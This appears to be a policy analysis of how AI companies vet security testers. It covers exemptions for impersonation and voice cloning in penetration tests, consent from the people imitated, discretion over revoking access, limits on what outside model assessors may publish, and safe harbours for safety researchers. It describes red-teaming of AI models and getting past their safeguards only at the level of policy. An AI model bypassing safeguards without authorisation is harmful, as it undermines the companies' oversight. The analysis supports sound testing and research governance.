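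Anthropic's exemptions each apply to a single section. The one for authorised testing begins "This section does not prohibit", and the surveillance section has its own, but the fraud section has none. That may be an oversight, but firms should not have to guess whether it is.

Impersonation is harder to defend. The ban's only exception is for clearly disclosed content, and a covert call is not disclosed. The testers could still argue that the ban concerns public disinformation, because it refers to misleading "audiences" and one help-desk agent is hardly an audience. The policy also forbids impersonation that convinces people they are dealing with a human when they are not. A consultant who speaks through voice-conversion software is human, but an autonomous voice agent that calls the help desk would come much closer to breaking this rule.

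Anthropic probably accepts invented pretexts in an authorised test, since it offers a tier for imitating real attackers, and real attackers use pretexts. It is much less clear that it accepts the use of a named person's identity. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, an index of its help articles, lists an article on exceptions to the usage policy, which a firm could sensibly read before asking the company directly.

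#### Why copying the exemption would not be enough

Anthropic could remove the doubt by repeating the intrusion exemption in the sections on fraud and impersonation. This would help the testers a lot, but it could leave the finance director worse off. The exemption depends on the system owner's permission, so the manufacturer could authorise her impersonation just as it authorises an attack on its payroll server. A better exemption would also require the consent of the person being impersonated.

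OpenAI's rule on likeness refers to the person's own consent, so the manufacturer's signature is not enough. The executive's consent would satisfy that rule, but the ban on deceit and impersonation has no similar exception. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* is more lenient, forbidding impersonation "without consent or legal right". It covers only that product, though, and a company might argue that "legal right" includes rights it has in an executive's identity. OpenAI can also grant specific partners exceptions to its usage policies, each limited to an approved use, and a testing firm that wants certainty would need one.

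OpenAI's authorisation rule for Daybreak covers data as well as systems. Like the PTES rule on client data, it allows the manufacturer to authorise the analysis of its recorded meetings without the agreement of the people speaking in them.

Each company may see only part of the test. ElevenLabs has the voice but may not have the contract, while Anthropic or OpenAI may have the script but no access to the call. None of them can easily judge whether the finance director has consented, and it would be odd to send her signed consent form to all three.

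A simpler option is to extend a procedure Anthropic already has. When a firm applies to serve clients, Anthropic requires a company officer to sign off, and it could have that officer also confirm that the firm will get written consent from every real person it imitates and will produce the forms if somebody complains. Some firms would sign without meaning it. But if a technician later discovered that the firm had cloned him without his consent, he could point to a broken promise, and Anthropic would have a clear reason to withdraw access.

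### How well a private licence works

These programmes are a kind of private licensing, and they are much faster than public licensing. If Anthropic meets its targets, a testing firm can get Red Team Access and approval for client work in about three weeks, while a single attack test on a European bank can take more than 14 months. AI companies can also change their requirements quickly. From 15 December 2026, for instance, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even for Defense Access.

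These companies can also take access away quickly. Anthropic can restore the normal safeguards on a firm's account, whereas the Shellter Project could not recall the leaked copy of its software. The firm would keep its scripts and finished programs but lose the access it had been relying on. It should therefore be able to end a test safely without the model, including removing its software from the client's network.

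#### Discretion and appeal

This speed also leaves firms with little protection against a mistake. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, which helps a firm that sent the wrong certificate more than one that does not know what it did wrong.

OpenAI lets users appeal against decisions under its usage policies, but it tells applicants for verification that its support staff cannot override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. It also admits that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue users. It apologised and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would get their access back. A public licensing authority would normally have to give reasons for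 such a decision, and a court could review it.

The companies' commercial interests make this discretion more worrying. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both looking for ways to expand their own security products, so they could end up deciding whether a competitor may use the best tools. These rules contain no evidence that either company has refused a firm because it competes with them, but a firm rejected without explanation could not rule that out. Written reasons and an outside reviewer for refusals would help, and would be a small burden compared with the reviews the companies already carry out.

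Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which gives that government some influence over a private company's decisions. A firm testing a European bank's links to interbank transfer systems might have its plan approved by the European Central Bank and still need that review before it could use Claude for the riskiest part. The US government has an understandable interest in who can attack payment systems, but the bank may not want to tell it which ones are being tested.

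#### Small firms and models without gatekeepers

A small firm can manage the paperwork for one programme. An established tester already has most of the material Anthropic asks for, and would need secure logins and company devices anyway. The burden grows if every AI company has its own forms, proofs and rules on client work. A firm that has the resources to qualify with only one company is also heavily exposed to changes in that company's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic could accept the same accreditation and still each make their own final decision.

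These rules do not apply to models that anyone can download. As with Shellter, vetting is worthwhile only if the restricted product is better than the free ones. OpenAI's completion figures suggest that its vetted customers at least get something its ordinary customers do not. An AI company can make sure that its own customers have the finance director's permission to clone her voice, but it cannot protect her from clones made with other tools.

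### What outside testers of AI models may keep and publish

Red teams that attack the AI models themselves need an invitation, because Anthropic forbids attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation and OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing". The terms of the invitation determine what the tester can do with the results.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research and teaching if they disclose nothing confidential and get OpenAI's written approval before publication. Confidential information includes the work itself and anything an unreleased model produced. An assessor may therefore have a file of successful attacks but be unable to use it for another client. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years,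 except for trade secrets. The published excerpts don't set a date for deleting the file.

Approval before publication can be relatively harmless. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open models and then submitted its post to the company for approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison with an unpublished draft. METR did so, disclosed the removal, and said its conclusions had not changed. Readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism, but they knew it was missing.

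A newer arrangement gives assessors more access but, in one respect, less freedom. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms for a six-week pilot beginning in December. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report's conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

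Transluce can tell the public if these restrictions affected its conclusions, which is a valuable safeguard. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

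Some delay before publication is reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors make them public. A company can often block a particular attack on its model, so a short delay protects users, as it does with a software flaw. But if the company must approve publication and has no deadline, it could keep an embarrassing result quiet. A fixed period, after which the assessor may publish a description without the working attack, would protect users without giving the company a veto.

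#### Safe harbours

Researchers without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued, even if they only want to report a problem. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer these researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Companies would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the rules for disclosure. They would also protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting an independent body approve researchers or by giving them a proper appeal.

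The second part would address much of the criticism of the verification programmes, because someone outside the AI company would have a say in who gets access. But a dishonest user can claim to be a researcher, and the company would have to tolerate suspicious activity for longer while someone checked. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions, such as prompt reporting, no access to other people's data, and no sharing of a working attack before the company has had time to respond.

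A safe harbour would only partly protect a red team that clones voices. ElevenLabs could promise not to close the testers' account, and Anthropic could promise not to sue over a call script, but neither promise would stop a finance director from complaining to a regulator or suing the testers if they used her voice without asking.
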